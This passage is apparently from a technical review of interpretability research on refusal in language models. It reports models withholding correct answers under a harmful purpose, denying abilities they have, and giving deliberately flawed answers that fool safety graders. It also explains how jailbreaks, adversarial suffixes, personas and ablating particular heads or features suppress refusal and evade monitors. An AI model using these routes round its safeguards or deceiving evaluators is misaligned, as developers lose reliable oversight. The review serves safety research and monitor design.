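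The table probably overstates how often the models gave harmful help, because the researchers counted refusals by looking for typical phrases. When another language model scored the responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, the ablation raised the scores by only 6% on average for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. The paper also reports no test with randomly chosen neurons, although the models' general knowledge barely changed after the ablation.

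Herring and colleagues repeated the procedure on the base models. They again found late-layer neurons that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but changing these neurons' activity mostly altered the text's topic or phrasing. They conclude that tuning turns an existing ability to distinguish the prompts into a sparse gate on behaviour.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because seven of the eight base models refused only 2% to 20% of the prompts, which left little to reduce. In the eighth, Qwen2.5 72B, refusals fell from 35% to 21%, so the neurons may have had some influence on refusal before tuning.

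Tuning probably doesn't put the same neurons to a new use either. The researchers compared the 200 most discriminating neurons in two of the models before and after tuning. Only 17 were the same in Llama 3.2 1B, and 28 in Qwen2.5 3B. This is more than chance would produce, but most of the neurons had changed. Their location stayed similar. In Llama, 82% of the 200 were in the last three layers before tuning and 87% afterwards. Neurons that distinguish prompts about capital cities or grammatical agreement also cluster there, so the location has little to do with harm.

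Kazemi and colleagues offer better evidence of continuity. For each of four tuned Qwen3 models, they examined the refusal neuron in the base version and found that its activity already separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones. In three of the base models, the neuron responded to harmful words such as "bomb", whereas in the tuned models it responded at the markers after the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues found that activity at those markers reflects the decision to refuse. Tuning may therefore change when the neuron fires and what its activity leads to, much as it seems to connect an existing familiarity signal to abstention.

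Both findings could be true, since a few important neurons might keep their role while tuning makes many others contribute too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety training, cautions against assuming that such components are the same or in the same place in any model other than the exact ones tested. It adds that finding a local mechanism for refusal doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

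### Whether training removes behaviour or masks it

When an intervention stops a tuned model from refusing, the model can often give coherent answers, so refusal training evidently leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Researchers have studied this in more detail with toxic language, which a model can produce without being asked.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gave an early account of how the preference-training method DPO makes a model less toxic. In this account, a few MLP neurons promote toxic words, and DPO leaves those neurons in place but reduces their activity through small changes in earlier layers.

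Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that this account explains only a small part of the effect. They trained four models with DPO and recorded each neuron's average activity. Then, in the original models, they set only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. If the account were complete, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. The table gives average toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

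| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only about 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across the network. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved the model away from toxicity into four groups, based on whether each neuron's output pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was originally positive or negative. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO, or more.

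That success is partly due to how the test selects neurons. The four groups contain every neuron that moved the model away from toxicity, which is 52% to 58% of the total, and exclude every neuron that moved it towards toxicity. The result does show that DPO combines suppression with promotion. In Llama, DPO lowered the activations of about half the neurons in the four groups, which point towards toxicity, and raised the activations of the rest, which point away from it.

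The neurons' output vectors barely changed during training. Yang and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions in many parts of the model could bring them back. Their experiments didn't test this directly.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides a behavioural example of masking in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the model on insecure code can lead it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it gave almost no such answers in the standard test. When the prompt included coding-assistant instructions that resembled the insecure code data, misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total. A developer who ran only the standard test would have seen little sign of the problem.

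Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO makes toxic text less likely but leaves the internal difference between toxic and harmless text intact, so a little more fine-tuning can restore the behaviour. Their method tries to remove that difference by training the model until a classifier struggles to tell from the model's internal activity whether a continuation is toxic. It also penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless text. In GPT-2 Small, this lowered the toxicity score to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO, and the improvement was harder to undo.

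The researchers tested only GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and the base version of Gemma 2B. Erasure may also work better for toxic language than for refusal, because a model that refuses when it detects harm must represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Erasing that difference could remove the signal that triggers the refusal.

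## How refusing and answering inhibit each other

Anthropic researchers decomposed attention scores and found a case where a refusal signal also suppresses the answer, which attribution graphs can easily miss. Two later studies of open models report the reverse, in which answering, or a willingness to answer, suppresses refusal.

### Wrong answers under a harmful purpose

In a preliminary note, *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they began each prompt with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

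That is about what guessing would produce. A model that always recognised the right option and deliberately chose the other would score close to zero, so the result looks more like a lost preference for the right answer. However, a model that deliberately answered half the questions wrongly would get the same score.

Haiku normally uses attention to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues asked it when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. "Correct answer" features were active on the tokens of that option, and features at the end of the prompt indicated that the answer should be one of the options. Together they raised the attention scores of certain heads, which carried the letter B forward. Weakening the "correct answer" features on B and strengthening them on another option changed Haiku's answer.

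Goel and colleagues considered three ways in which a harmful purpose could disrupt this process.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku comes to represent the wrong option as correct | The "correct answer" feature is stronger on the wrong option | It was stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases |
| The heads pick the right option, but a later layer reverses the choice | The heads still attend more to the right option | They often attended more to the wrong one |
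| Refusal features disrupt the heads' attention | Suppressing a refusal feature restores accuracy | Accuracy rose to 93% |

So Haiku usually still represented the right answer, but the "correct answer" feature was weaker than before. The refusal feature responsible, which Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary text when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

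### How the refusal feature lowers attention

The "refuse and redirect" feature interacts with features that detect harm in the text the heads might attend to. When paired with these harm features, its effect on the attention score was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with the "correct answer" features is negligible.

This interaction competes with the one that normally favours the right option. The table gives made-up numbers for one head.

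| Contribution to the attention score | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct answer" and "answer needed" | +3 | +1 |
| Harm and "refuse and redirect" | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row reduces the right option's share of the attention the head divides between the two options from 88% to 50%. Lowering both scores by the same amount would not change that share, so the harm features must lower the right option's score more than the wrong one's. This is plausible because the right option is the one that would help the user do harm.

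When Goel and colleagues steered the "refuse and redirect" feature down, the heads again attended more to the correct option overall. Changing only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

It is less certain that this feature causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Its effect on an attention score is the product of its activation, the harm feature's activation and a negative weight. If steering pushed its activation below zero, the product would become positive, and the heads would attend more to whichever option had more harm activity. That could offset other causes of the wrong answers. Setting the feature to zero would avoid this problem.

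Suppressing the harm feature on the right option should also have restored accuracy, but did so inconsistently. Strengthening it on the wrong option worked better, raising accuracy to 81%, but required steering at more layers, including earlier ones. Several harm features may contribute to the effect. If so, suppressing one would leave the others in place, while a large increase in one could outweigh them all. Goel and colleagues also found that activity their features don't capture interacts with "refuse and redirect", and they don't explain why strengthening worked better than suppression.

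The base version of Haiku answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements, so the behaviour comes from post-training. It isn't known whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

The mechanism may also contribute to other ways of withholding an answer. Goel and colleagues found a similar negative interaction with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, when Haiku usually declines to diagnose them and recommends a doctor. They found another when a user asked for a fake invoice and Haiku offered a template for a legitimate one. They describe these findings as starting points for further work.

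### Harm pressure in other models

The effect is much weaker in at least one other model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a similar test of Qwen3.6-27B on biology and chemistry questions. The researchers first established which answer the model normally gave, then added a harmful purpose. Excluding refusals and inconsistent answers, the answer changed in 73 of 4,056 cases (1.8%). The model's written reasoning often included the conclusion that it should refuse, but the model then answered truthfully.

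Other models may also choose between options differently. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues this for Llama 3 models, using prompts that list the options before the question. A transformer's activity at one token can't depend on later tokens, so the model can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question. Yet in three combinations of model and subject, Llama answered at least 90% of questions correctly in either order and relied on nearly the same attention heads in both. This shows that "correct answer" features can't be the whole mechanism, but it doesn't rule them out, because the same heads might respond to such a feature when there is one and to something else when there isn't.

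The same reasoning suggests testing the account of Haiku by moving the harmful statement after the options. The statement originally came before them, so the harm features on each option could reflect the user's purpose. After the move, those features could depend only on the options and whatever preceded them, so the account predicts a weaker effect unless the options look dangerous by themselves.

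### When a letter replaces a refusal

A model that must reply with a single letter cannot explain a refusal. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) tested 14 models on harmful requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. Many models that refused the original request chose or justified an option instead. Adding an option to refuse restored much of the lost refusal in several models.

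In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and made open-ended versions by removing the options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they had refused in open-ended form.

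The researchers measured refusal by the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I". This word opened 99.5% of its refusals to the open-ended questions and 1.7% of its other responses. They then took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt included the options but no instruction about the format, the probability of "I" was still about 0.5. Telling Llama to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05, so the instruction matters much more than the options.

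Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the heads that select a letter also suppress refusal. To test this, they ranked Llama's heads by how much each one directly raises the logits of A, B, C and D, and ablated the top ten. The probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I", their measure of refusal, rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. In Qwen3-8B, ablation had less effect on the right letter, and the refusal measure stayed near zero.

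In Llama, the rise from 0.007 to 0.05 is roughly sevenfold, but it recovers less than a tenth of the gap to the 0.5 seen without the format instruction. The researchers describe the same level, 0.05, as a collapse of refusal when the instruction causes it.

Even this small rise could occur without the heads inhibiting refusal. Suppose the four answer letters have a combined probability of 97.3%, including 77% for the right one, and "I" has 0.75%. Lowering all four letters' logits by 2.1 would reduce the right letter to about 65% and raise "I" to about 5%, without changing the logit of "I". The researchers saw these same changes, and one would expect removing heads chosen for raising the letters' logits to lower them. A rise in "I" relative to other words that aren't answer letters, such as "The", would be better evidence of inhibition.

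The order of the layers is another difficulty. The heads that the researchers ablated are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the refusal signal to be lower for multiple-choice questions at layer 11. At that layer, for questions Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activity and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended versions and less than 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests.

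The model's choice of letter can't easily explain the low refusal signal either, since the right letter becomes likely only at layers 15 to 18. Something seems to have kept the signal low before Llama settled on an answer. The format instruction might suppress the signal in the early layers, or it might prevent whatever normally promotes refusal from becoming active. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

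The evidence that refusal suppresses answering in Haiku is much stronger than the evidence that answering suppresses refusal in Llama, because changing one feature restored most of Haiku's accuracy, whereas removing ten heads restored little of Llama's refusal. The answer format may have affected both results, though. Haiku had to answer with a letter, so its refusal features may have been able to affect only which letter it chose. It might have refused openly if it could have written a sentence.

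### A persona that stops refusal

The persona a model adopts can also affect whether it refuses, and so can its impression of the user. *Who's asking?* (2024) found that a safety-tuned chat model was more likely to answer dangerous questions from a user it perceived as altruistic than from one it perceived as selfish.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took each model's average activity under instructions to give complete, direct answers and subtracted its average under instructions to withhold information. They then added the resulting persona direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also removed the persona direction at one layer or added the refusal direction. The table shows how often the models refused.

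| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Add persona at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Add persona, remove it at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Add persona, remove it at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Add persona, remove it at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Add persona, remove it at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Add persona, remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
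| Add persona, add refusal at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Add persona, add refusal at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a late gate, meaning that the model still computes that it should refuse, but the persona prevents that decision from affecting its response. Removing the persona at layers 20 to 22 lets the decision affect the response again, and adding refusal helps only after the persona has entered the residual stream.

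Much of this pattern follows from where they added the persona. Removing it at layer 18 could not work because the persona wasn't there yet, and removing it at layer 20 undid the addition before it could affect the next layer. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative because they suggest that by layer 24 the persona had already influenced other activity in ways that removing its direction no longer reversed.

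The failure of early refusal steering is also weak evidence, because the steering seems to have damaged the responses. The researchers classified 95.8% of Llama's responses as harmful compliance, but a separate judge gave the responses an average of only 0.01 out of 3 for harmful information. Zhong and Li accept that adding refusal early may cause a separate kind of failure.

The experiment shows that a change at layer 20 can stop a refusal without altering how earlier layers process the request, but it doesn't show that the models normally have a persona gate there. The direction came partly from prompts that told the models to refuse, so adding it may act against refusal directly. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which Zhong and Li consider too small for direct cancellation. But adding a vector of length 10 with a similarity of −0.18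 subtracts 1.8 along the refusal direction, which could matter if the refusal signal is weak.

Stopping a refusal also didn't always produce a harmful answer. With the persona added, 42.2% of Llama's responses counted as harmful. Another 56.2% were neither harmful nor refusals, and such responses were typically incoherent or off-topic. The models' answers to 50 harmless questions stayed coherent, so the persona didn't damage their output in general.

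A better test would create the persona with an ordinary prompt and then remove its direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did something similar with roleplay prompts, apparently in a model that isn't a transformer. Removing the persona direction alone didn't restore refusal, so the researchers also had to strengthen the refusal direction. They found that the persona direction pointed partly against refusal in the non-transformer models but partly towards it in the transformers, so a roleplay persona may differ from the compliant persona that Zhong and Li studied.

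*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed the refusal direction while varying the persona instructions. In OLMo, the differences in compliance between personas almost disappeared. This is consistent with personas affecting compliance through refusal, but OLMo's compliance with borderline requests also rose from 75% to 100%, which left no room for differences.

### What test results can hide

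Multiple-choice scores are a common measure of dangerous knowledge, but if a prompt mentions a harmful purpose, a low score could mean that the model is withholding what it knows, as Haiku did. When the model must answer with only a letter, a high score indicates knowledge but is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse in conversation. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama was about as accurate on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused, and they recommend testing both formats.

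A model whose answer is marked wrong may not be withholding the right one, because the answer key may be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a model without refusal training to check WMDP's answers. It flagged 20% as incorrect and another 10% as ambiguous or having no correct option. When they checked an earlier set of harm-pressure responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the results contradicted 34% of the labels on responses marked as lies. Comparing a model's answers with and without the harmful purpose largely avoids this problem, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether the model's usual answer is correct.

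Models can also deny an ability that they have. In Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, Claude 3 Sonnet said that it could draw a cat from text characters, but when asked about a bomb, it said that it couldn't draw anything that way. In about three-quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, the model denied the ability only for the unpleasant one. It never denied it only for the pleasant one. These were selected examples with a particular wording, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

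Safety tests can make the opposite mistake by counting a response as dangerous when it wouldn't work. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors. A grader that can't spot the errors would score the response as a failure to refuse. The study found that probes of the models' internal activity could detect these responses.

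Developers have several ways to look for withheld knowledge, but none is fully reliable. They can suppress a refusal feature and repeat the test, as Goel and colleagues did. They can also test a version of the model without harmlessness training, which Anthropic notes can give more accurate results, but even that version may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Lie detectors are less dependable. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors based on activations or token probabilities had accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that their trained detectors barely outperformed prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lies. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* did better by training Qwen3.6-27B to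 answer questions about its own behaviour. Averaged over several tests, this method ranked a random bad response as more suspicious than a random acceptable one about 91% of the time. On harm pressure, however, it did slightly worse than the best alternative.

A model may recognise harm and still comply, so the absence of a refusal can be misleading too. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some layers to save computation, trained probes to read harmful intent from each layer. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 produced a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 had detected harmful intent. In one case, the model wrote a fake news report when it skipped layer 21. A monitor that reads the earlier layers could flag such prompts. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so these cases don't show that something suppressed a refusal already under way.

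## What jailbreaks do to refusal

A successful jailbreak doesn't show why the model failed to refuse. The model may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so and complied anyway. The difference matters for defence because a monitor can detect a harm signal only in the second case. Researchers have found evidence of both failures, sometimes in the same model under different attacks.

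### A suffix that draws attention away

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what happens to the refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 requests that it normally refused, using three versions of each: the request alone, the request followed by an adversarial suffix (usually meaningless text), and the request followed by random text of the same length.

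At the last token of the prompt, the model's activity pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random text. With the adversarial suffix, it pointed along that direction about as little as for harmless requests.

The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful request. When the suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

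This shift can happen without anything lowering the heads' attention scores for the request. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, one from the request with a score of 2 and another with a score of 0. The request gets 88% of the attention. If the attacker adds a token with a score of 4, the request's share drops to 12%, although its own score hasn't changed. Arditi and colleagues reported how the heads divided their attention, and that measurement can't distinguish such competition from true inhibition.

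They also studied only one suffix in one small model, and they observed the heads but didn't test whether restoring their attention would bring refusal back. According to *HARC*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif later gave a similar description of successful suffixes, as hijacking attention and suppressing the refusal direction.

### Heads that fall silent under attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, surveyed hundreds of attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They needed pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request but gave a harmful answer to the attacked version. About 10,000 attempts yielded 378 usable pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The results therefore describe the rare attacks that worked, and they pool several kinds of attack that may not affect the model in the same way.

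For each head, the researchers measured how far its output at the end of the instruction supported the refusal direction, which they took from layer 12 in Llama 3 and layer 14 in Llama 2. To score heads in earlier layers, they traced the direction backwards through the attention weights, leaving out the MLPs and normalisation. They then compared the distributions of scores for ordinary, harmful and attacked requests by their overlap:

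overlap = ∫ min(*p*₁(*x*), *p*₂(*x*)) d*x*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two distributions. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The researchers counted a head as sensitive to harm if its scores for harmful and ordinary requests overlapped by less than 0.5. If its scores for harmful and attacked requests also overlapped by less than 0.5, they classed it by whether the attack had weakened or strengthened it.

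Of the 416 heads examined in Llama 3, jailbreaks left 80 harm-sensitive heads largely unchanged, weakened 21 and strengthened 17. In Llama 2, the counts were 43, 20 and 19 out of 480. More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mostly in layers 5 to 12. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff: in Llama 3, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 7 weakened heads and a cutoff of 0.6 gives 45.

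Yin and colleagues tested whether silencing the weakened heads could make a model comply. They subtracted a refusal-supporting vector from those heads' outputs while the model processed plain harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers was about zero before this change, and the table shows the rate after it.

| Heads changed | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weakened heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
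| All weakened heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| The same number of random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Pushing a few early heads against refusal is therefore enough to stop it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may also work in other ways. The researchers didn't match the subtraction to the activity they had seen under attack, so it could be stronger than anything an attack does to these heads. They also don't report choosing the random heads from the same layers, which matters because a change in an early layer can affect every later one. They didn't run the most direct test, which would be to restore the weakened heads' normal output during a successful attack and see whether the model refuses again.

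In Llama 3 70B, changing 8 weakened heads had almost no effect, and raising the rate of harmful answers above 95% required changing about 40. The test used only 50 requests, but its result is consistent with the redundancy other researchers have found among the components of refusal.

### What survives the attack

Yin and colleagues argue that attacks bypass a model's safety signals without erasing them. Their main evidence is that heads in the middle layers remain active along the refusal direction even when an attack succeeds. The table gives the average size of this activity, ignoring its sign. The last column covers attacks during which the researchers also suppressed the strengthened heads. The scales differ between models, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

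| Model | Plain harmful request | Successful attack | Attack, strengthened heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

Attacks lowered the activity by 44% in Llama 2, 28% in the smaller Llama 3 and 11% in the larger one, so more than half remained in all three models. Suppressing the strengthened heads removed only another 14% to 18%, so most of the remaining activity came from elsewhere.

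This measure is hard to interpret because it ignores the sign of each head's contribution. If one head contributes +1 to refusal and another contributes −1, the average size is 1 but the total is 0. Many heads could therefore stay active while their combined support for refusal disappeared. This would reconcile the result with the suffix experiment, where the total fell to about the level of harmless requests.

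It is also unclear whether the strengthened heads respond to harm. When the researchers split each head's score between the words of the original request and the words the attack had added, the request's words had little effect on either the weakened or the strengthened heads. The added words lowered the weakened heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' scores by about the same amount. The strengthened heads might instead detect text that looks like an attack. The ordinary requests used for comparison contained no such text, so the experiment can't rule this out. Adding the same attack wording to harmless requests would help settle the question.

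Detecting attack-like text could be useful in itself for a monitor. Yin and colleagues built a detector that measures how far each component's output points along the refusal direction, compares this with its usual level on ordinary requests, and averages the highest results. It needs no training, although the researchers used labelled prompts to choose the components and the threshold. They scored it by F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Across ten tests, the Llama 3 8B version averaged 0.888, slightly better than WildGuard, a classifier trained for the purpose, which averaged 0.880. The Gemma 2 2B version scored 0.853, while counting the model's own refusals as detections scored 0.470.

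False alarms would limit the detector's use. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the Llama 3 version correctly passed only 42%. This was better than the model itself, which accepted just 33%, but a service that blocked every flagged prompt would still reject most of these harmless ones. The detector's success is also weak support for the account of specialised heads, because the Llama 3 version averages signals from 875 components, far more than the 17 strengthened heads.

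### Safety features that other features hold down

A feature that supports refusal can also become inactive because other features inhibit it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for such features in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any one prompt. Most are unrelated to the prompt, so it is hard to find the few that would have been active without inhibition.

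Swain and Dutta rank features by a score they call Counterfactual Activation Potential:

score = drive × suppression strength × effect on refusal

Drive measures how closely the residual stream matches the pattern that activates the feature. Suppression strength is the total inhibition from active features with negative connections to this one, where each contributes its activation multiplied by the size of its connection. Both quantities are expressed in standard deviations above or below the average for the features being compared. The effect on refusal is the share of refused prompts that the model complies with once the feature is set to zero.

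Measuring how silencing each feature affects refusal would take too long, so the researchers first selected 50 candidates per model that fired more often, more strongly and more consistently on refused prompts than on harmless ones. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates reversed at least one refusal when silenced. One reversal is a low threshold, but some features had much larger effects. Silencing the most influential one reversed 54% of refusals in Qwen3-8B and 82.5% in Gemma 3 4B. These effects are surprisingly large for single features, given how much redundancy other studies have found.

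The researchers then used another language model to rewrite refused requests until the target model complied. The rewrites changed how a request was framed, for example as fiction, but not what was requested. The researchers measured ten features in each of three instruction-tuned models before and after the rewriting. The table shows how many features changed in each way.

| | Suppression rose | Suppression fell |
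|---|---|---|
| Feature became less active | 19 | 1 |
| Feature became more active | 2 | 8 |

Features tended to become less active when the suppression acting on them increased. For the features with the highest scores, suppression typically rose two- to fourfold, and activity fell by up to 80%. The most extreme case was a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose suppression quadrupled while its activation dropped from 59.6 to 11.9.

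The score is less informative than this suggests. It can be high when two of the three quantities are below average, because their negative values multiply to give a positive number, although Swain and Dutta say it is high only when all three are high. One Gemma 3 feature was less driven (−0.719) and less suppressed (−0.684) than the average candidate. With an effect on refusal of 0.717, it still scored +0.353, the highest of the ten features tested in that model. The test also left out the four highest-scoring features in Gemma 3, and the second, third and fourth highest in Qwen3-1.7B. It therefore can't establish that a high score identifies the features that jailbreaks suppress most.

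### Whether a negative connection is real inhibition

Swain and Dutta calculate connections from the transcoders' fixed weights by comparing what one feature writes with what another reads. But a transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so many unrelated pairs will have slightly negative connections by chance. If a longer or more elaborate prompt activates more features, their combined suppression could rise without any of them being a dedicated inhibitor. Swain and Dutta discard the weakest connections but don't check how much the results depend on the cutoff.

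In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the calculated amount of suppression did not predict whether a feature would turn off. Suppression rose 3.2- to 6.6-fold for all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the prompt. One feature's activation stayed at 90.5 while the suppression acting on it rose 4.7-fold, and three features that were already active became more so. Swain and Dutta suggest that some of the ten features act mainly while the model is writing and that others respond to the structure of longer prompts.

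Drive has a related weakness, because the residual stream already includes what the suppressors have written. The feature in the earlier example receives +3 from one source and −2.5 from another, so its drive is 0.5. Finding suppressed features requires knowing the drive without the suppressor, which is 3 here, and the score doesn't recover that value.

Even when suppression rises, a loss of support may cause most of the fall in a feature's activity. Suppose a feature receives 4 units of support and 0.5 of suppression before the request is rewritten, and 2 and 1.5 afterward. Its total input falls from 3.5 to 0.5. Suppression has tripled, but two-thirds of the fall comes from the lost support. Presenting a request as fiction could easily remove some of the wording that normally activates a safety feature. Swain and Dutta report the change in suppression but not in support.

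Their strongest evidence for real inhibition comes from amplifying a feature's suppressors while leaving the refused prompt unchanged.

| Change during the response | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active features in the same layers × 8 | −6% | 5% |

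At least some of the negative connections therefore have the effect expected from their weights. But quadrupling the suppressors lowered the safety feature's activity by only 35%, less than half the fall in the Qwen3-1.7B case where a jailbreak quadrupled suppression. The 35% is an average and the Qwen3-1.7B case is an extreme, but lost support may still explain part of the difference. The amplified suppressors also affect many other features, so the model might comply for reasons unrelated to the safety feature. Holding that feature at its normal level during the experiment would show how much of the effect depends on it.

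Restoring a suppressed feature rarely brought refusal back. In Gemma 2 2B, Swain and Dutta set one feature at a time to its activation on the original request, and the model refused only 27 of 182 jailbroken prompts. Removing one feature had reversed 85% of refusals, but restoring it brought refusal back only 10% of the time. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal requires several features at once. Another possibility is that these jailbreaks worked mainly by some other route and the feature's decline was a side effect.

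They also tested a monitor that takes drive and suppression as inputs. In Gemma 2 2B, it ranked a random refused prompt above a random harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 67% for a monitor that used the activity of all the features. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 72% and 42%, but 42% is worse than guessing, so it is a poor baseline. They trained and tested the monitor on prompts that the model had refused, so its performance on successful jailbreaks, where reading suppressed features should help most, is unknown.

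### Harm that the model never recognises

A jailbreak doesn't need to suppress refusal if nothing in the model triggers it. This happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku when Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues disguised the word "bomb" as the initials of four other words. In the attribution graph, each word had its own path to the output, and each path promoted one letter. No feature for bombs was active before the output, so the usual refusal chain did not start.

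After writing the word, Haiku still wrote a sentence of instructions and refused only at the start of the next sentence. The researchers attribute the delay to features that favour a grammatical continuation, which outweighed the pressure to refuse mid-sentence.

A monitor that checked Haiku's activity before the model replied would have found little to flag. Better suppression or restoration of refusal features wouldn't have helped either, since they were behaving normally for a prompt that looked harmless. A defence against this kind of attack has to help the model combine the pieces earlier or check the response as the model writes it.

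### Harm that the model registers too late

*HARC* tests whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B represent harmfulness while they are writing a response. It starts with the prompt, where models have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, and then calculates two more directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. The harm direction separates harmful responses from harmless ones, and the refusal direction separates refusals from harmful responses to the same requests.

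They compared three attacks, which affected Llama in different ways.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | During the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both signals strong |
| Rewrites the request in more innocent terms | Lower than for harmless requests | Present | Both signals strong |
| Hides the request in code | Near the level for harmless requests | Near the level for harmless requests | Both signals moderate |

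The persona attack resembles the cases where a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse. The code attack looks more like the disguised word in Haiku. The rewriting attack is the strangest because the model complies even though the refusal signal is present. If that signal controlled the response, the model should have refused. These readings come from layer 27 of 32, where the direction may reflect something other than the decision to refuse.

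The pattern was also less distinct in Qwen. The persona and rewriting attacks left both prompt signals at moderate to high levels, though lower than for plain harmful requests. Hiding the request in code again made it look harmless. The result for code could be misleading, because the researchers measured the signals at the last token of the instruction, and that token may differ for reasons unrelated to harm when a prompt ends in code.

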